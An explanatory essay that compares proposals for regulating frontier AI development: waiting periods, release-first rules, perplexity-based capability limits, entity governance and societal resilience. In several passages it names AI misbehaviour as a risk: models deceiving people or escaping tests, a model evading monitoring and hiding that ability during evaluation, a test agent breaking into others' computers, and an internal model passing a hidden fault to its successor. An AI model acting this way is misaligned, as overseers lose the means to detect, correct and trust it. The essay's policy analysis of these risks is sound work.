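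Other critics oppose the plan because it would regulate too much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

The wording of the rule could also weaken it. Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities" and research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The new model can presumably still work on safety or ordinary products from the first day. But a tool that a model writes for one purpose may be useful for another, and an outsider would struggle to tell which purpose it was originally written for.

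The American drug law of 1938 contained a similar wait, which let a company sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval. This history suggests that a wait is more useful when someone with the power to extend it is checking the product. The comparison fails because a drug company lost all the income from its new drug while it waited, whereas an AI company can keep selling its old model and loses only the extra income the new one would have earned.

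### Release first, research afterwards

Patel would keep the wait but require the model to be public during it. A company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. The company could still take time before release to test the model and build safeguards. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the wait. The mid-2026 essay had suggested the same order in a footnote, for models that can do all or nearly all AI research work.

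Anthropic's internal models have been about two months ahead of its public ones on average, so the amendment would reverse the usual order. It would also change the decision to withhold the product in the earlier example, where S = 250, A = 200, V = 150 and the loss from copying was L = 60. The developer kept the product there because release would have earned only 50. Suppose now that all the private value comes from building successors, which the law allows only after release. Keeping the product is then worth nothing, and releasing it is worth 50 + 150 − 60 = 140, or a little less because of the wait.

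Some people think the strongest models are too dangerous to release. Patel responds that if a company can't monitor a model well enough to stop it helping with a bioweapon, the company can't trust it to build a more powerful model either. In Patel's view, the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before automating its research.

Patel's argument doesn't hold for every danger. A model might do exactly what it is told and still be unsafe to release, because one terrorist among millions of users might trick it once. The company's own engineers are far fewer and easier to watch. It works better for models that deceive people or escape from tests, which seem to be much of what worries employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. The amendment would in effect ban using those models for AI research until the company fixed the problem.

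A company might comply by releasing the model at a price almost nobody would pay, or in a version so restricted that the public learned little from it. It might also keep building with an old public model that it had given better tools and much more computing power. If the government blocked a release, as it did in June, the company could lose the right to use its own model for research.

The encryption rules of the 1990s also led some companies to sell two versions of a product, and officials had a simple test for the weaker one. No comparable test would show whether a public AI model was close enough to the internal one. The encryption rules also set a maximum strength for what foreigners could get, whereas Patel wants something closer to a minimum for the public.

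### An agreed limit on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in an OpenAI statement called *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Such limits could apply to unreleased models too.

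Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave the correct pieces probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Lower figures are better. Each company would commit to stay on the safe side of a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone.

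Perplexity should partly reflect improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A limit based on perplexity would also let other companies catch up with the leader, so capability might become less concentrated while everyone obeyed it. But each company would have to trust the others' perplexity figures or let somebody check them.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but identified three drawbacks. The most basic is that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives most of the figures in the table. The comparison of o3's loss with GPT-4o's comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single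 AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, which would let the company avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

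Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual danger, but a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide that ability during a test.

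Scores are also hard to compare across companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, developers divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. A regulator could start by comparing each company's models with its earlier ones, but a limit that applied to every company would need a common test.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading companies are similar, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. The effect could be much smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

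The American ban on supersonic flight over land also limited speed, a convenient measure, when the concern was noise, so manufacturers had little reason to build quieter supersonic aircraft. The FAA can now propose a noise standard because engineers know how to measure a sonic boom on the ground. AI researchers have no equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, and developers could fake a model's perplexity much more easily than manufacturers could fake an aircraft's speed.

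### Rules for the company instead of the model

A rule could instead apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, whatever models it has. Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues discuss this approach, which they call entity governance, in *Position* (2026). Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which such a rule would cover. They suggest requiring reporting channels, safety teams and clear responsibility, and possibly registration or a licence.

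Their main reason is that a model's abilities increasingly depend on things other than its training. A company can give it more computing power when it answers, connect it to better tools or combine it with secret data. A test of the model alone may not show what the company can do with it, and the gap between tested and actual abilities is likely to be largest inside a company with a great deal of computing power.

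Thresholds based on training compute are also becoming less effective. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law on frontier models applies only above that threshold, so it may not cover some of the strongest models. A spending threshold would be harder to avoid through more efficient training, and a company could not escape its duties by keeping a model unreleased or calling it an update.

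Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licences may favour established companies and that internal safety procedures can become box-ticking. Entity rules also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can modify and run after the original developer has complied.

In France, where some duties begin at 50 employees, some companies stayed just below that threshold and innovated less. A frontier AI developer could hardly stay small to avoid a rule, because competing at the frontier costs far more than a small company could spend. A high threshold would also spare most start-ups, although companies might split their research among subsidiaries or partners unless the law counted them together.

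### What rules on use still do better

Rules on use have a practical advantage over all these proposals, because a sale or a public release is hard to hide. Officials can buy the product, test it and hear complaints from customers. To enforce a wait on internal research, they would have to know which model each team was using and for what. Evaluators inside the company might find out, but the government would need many people with scarce skills, whom leading AI companies would also be trying to hire.

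Leaving research unregulated also protects work that nobody wants to stop. The US secrecy order on George Davida's encryption device restrained an academic who had sold nothing. A strict rule on training or internal use could similarly delay researchers who need to run a model to find its faults. Anthropic's waiting period avoids some of this problem by covering only research on capabilities, but that also makes it harder to check.

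Perault's main concern is competition, and the record of drug approval suggests that fixed costs do fall hardest on small companies. That supports exempting small developers, but it is a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the largest companies. The OpenAI statement itself accepts that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

Perault's version of regulating use punishes harm after the fact, which also gives companies less reason to delay release than a system of permission does. It can cover internal use too, since a company whose test agent breaks into somebody else's computers has caused harm whether or not the model was for sale. The threat of punishment is less useful against a catastrophe, because the company might be unable to pay for the damage, or nobody might be left to enforce the law.

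Society can also prepare for AI capabilities that rules fail to contain. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which would leave time to adapt. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order. An American plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, so someone who got dangerous instructions from an AI model might still be unable to obtain the materials.

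Resilience helps even when no one knows which company has the best model, and it also helps against stolen and open-weight models. It increases the benefits of release, because defenders need access to strong models, and reduces the harm release can do. But stronger hospitals and safer software would not stop an internal model from passing a hidden fault to its successor. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. If it does so quickly, there may be little time to adapt.

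IBM's work on the DES cipher is a good example of resilience because it protected users against an attack the public did not yet know about. But IBM had to strengthen one cipher before anyone depended on it, while today's defenders have to repair millions of systems already in use, often without knowing what the next attack will be.
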